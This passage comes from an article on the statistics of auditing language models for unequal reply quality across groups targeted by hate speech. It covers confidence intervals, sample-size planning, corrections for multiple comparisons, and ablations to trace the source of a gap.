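The usual formula is also unreliable for samples this small. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) found that intervals based on the CLT perform poorly in small tests, as do those from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data. They recommend other standard methods or Bayesian ones.

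One alternative is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 20 of 22 replies are good, the usual formula gives an interval from 79% to 103%, though a share can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 97%. The difference matters even more for refusals. If a model refuses none of 22 requests, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 15%.

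To plan an audit, researchers can calculate how many messages they need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table shows how many messages the audit needs if it compares every pair of seven groups and corrects for making 21 comparisons.

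| Shares of good replies | Messages per group, one comparison | Messages per group, 21 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 150 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 560 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 2,090 |

MultiTarget-CONAN has only 220 pairs about disabled people. With 220 messages about each of two groups, an audit would have a 68% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 80%. Comparing all the pairs about disabled people with all 1,335 about Muslims, the largest group, would raise that chance to 86%. But the larger sample wouldn't help auditors compare disabled people with Roma.

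An audit with counterfactual pairs needs fewer messages, because the two messages in a pair tend to be similarly easy or hard. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 pairs are enough to detect a difference between 70% and 80%.

Filling every cell to this standard would take 17,400 messages, with 290 for each combination of 12 groups and five types of hate. A smaller audit could use 290 messages per group, or 58 for each type, for a total of 3,480. It could detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, but each cell's result would be uncertain by up to 13 points either way. A surprising result in one cell would therefore be a reason to collect more messages before drawing a conclusion.

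### Correcting for many comparisons

In 20 independent tests of gaps that don't exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. The Holm method gives the same protection but misses fewer real gaps. With m tests, it works like this:

1. Put the p-values in order, starting with the smallest.
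2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. Only the gaps before it count as significant.

Correcting for multiple tests changes which of Islam's results on gender and persuasion are significant. There are 12 tests, one for each of the three parts and the total score in each of three models. Seven have p-values below 0.05, but only four remain significant under the Holm method: the certainty scores in all three models and GPT-4o's total score. The finding that messages for women are more hedged is therefore still well supported, but the difference in Llama's total score is no longer significant.

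A gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist. To conclude that two groups get equally good replies, auditors should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. For a limit of 5 percentage points and shares near 80%, this takes about 1,100 messages per group.

The report should give the number of messages, refusal rate, share of good replies and interval for each cell, next to the overall average. An average over a merged row, like the one Alali and colleagues used for nine small groups, can hide a failure in any one of them, so it is better to print the small rows separately with their wide intervals.

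Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard form, the Fairness Card, for recording the model version, prompts, sampling settings, how refusals were handled, scoring method and other choices. They acknowledge that a company could still pick prompts that make its model look good. Publishing the groups, prompts and main comparisons before generating any replies would make that harder.

### Tracing a gap to its source

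Once an audit finds a gap, researchers can look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and keeping the messages and everything else the same. What matters is whether the gap changes:

Change in gap = (Q(g) − Q(r)) after − (Q(g) − Q(r)) before

This table shows invented results for a model whose replies about Roma are worse than those about Muslims.

| Version | Good replies, Roma | Good replies, Muslims | Gap |
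|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Without the safety prompt | 64% | 84% | 20 points |
| With facts chosen by experts | 77% | 83% | 6 points |
| Original replies, different raters | 58% | 79% | 21 points |

Removing the safety prompt improves the replies about both groups equally, so the prompt lowers quality but doesn't cause the gap. A different panel finds nearly the same gap, so the first raters' strictness probably isn't the cause either. Giving the model facts from experts removes most of the gap, which suggests that the model or its search system lacks good information about Roma. Researchers could find out which by comparing replies written without retrieval, with the tool's own search results and with the experts' facts.

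Training data is harder to test. Researchers who fine-tune their own model could train two copies on the same number of pairs, replacing 200 pairs about Muslims with 200 about Roma in one copy. The total stays the same because extra data could improve replies about every group. The leave-one-target-out test instead removes a group's pairs. Users of a closed chat model can't change its training data, but they can vary the prompt, the facts and the raters.

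*Deconstructing Stereotypes* is a good example of a controlled comparison because it kept the sampling settings fixed across its four prompts. But the prompt with labels added three at once, so the experiment can't show which label helped.

Its results also show why changing one thing at a time isn't always enough. In English, adding the implied statement lowered cogency by 0.45 points when the prompt had no labels, but raised it by 0.21 when it did. A researcher who tested the statement only without labels would have concluded that it makes replies less cogent. Tests of what causes a gap between groups could mislead in the same way. For example, good facts might not help if a cautious system prompt keeps the model from using them. Researchers should therefore also test the most plausible causes together.
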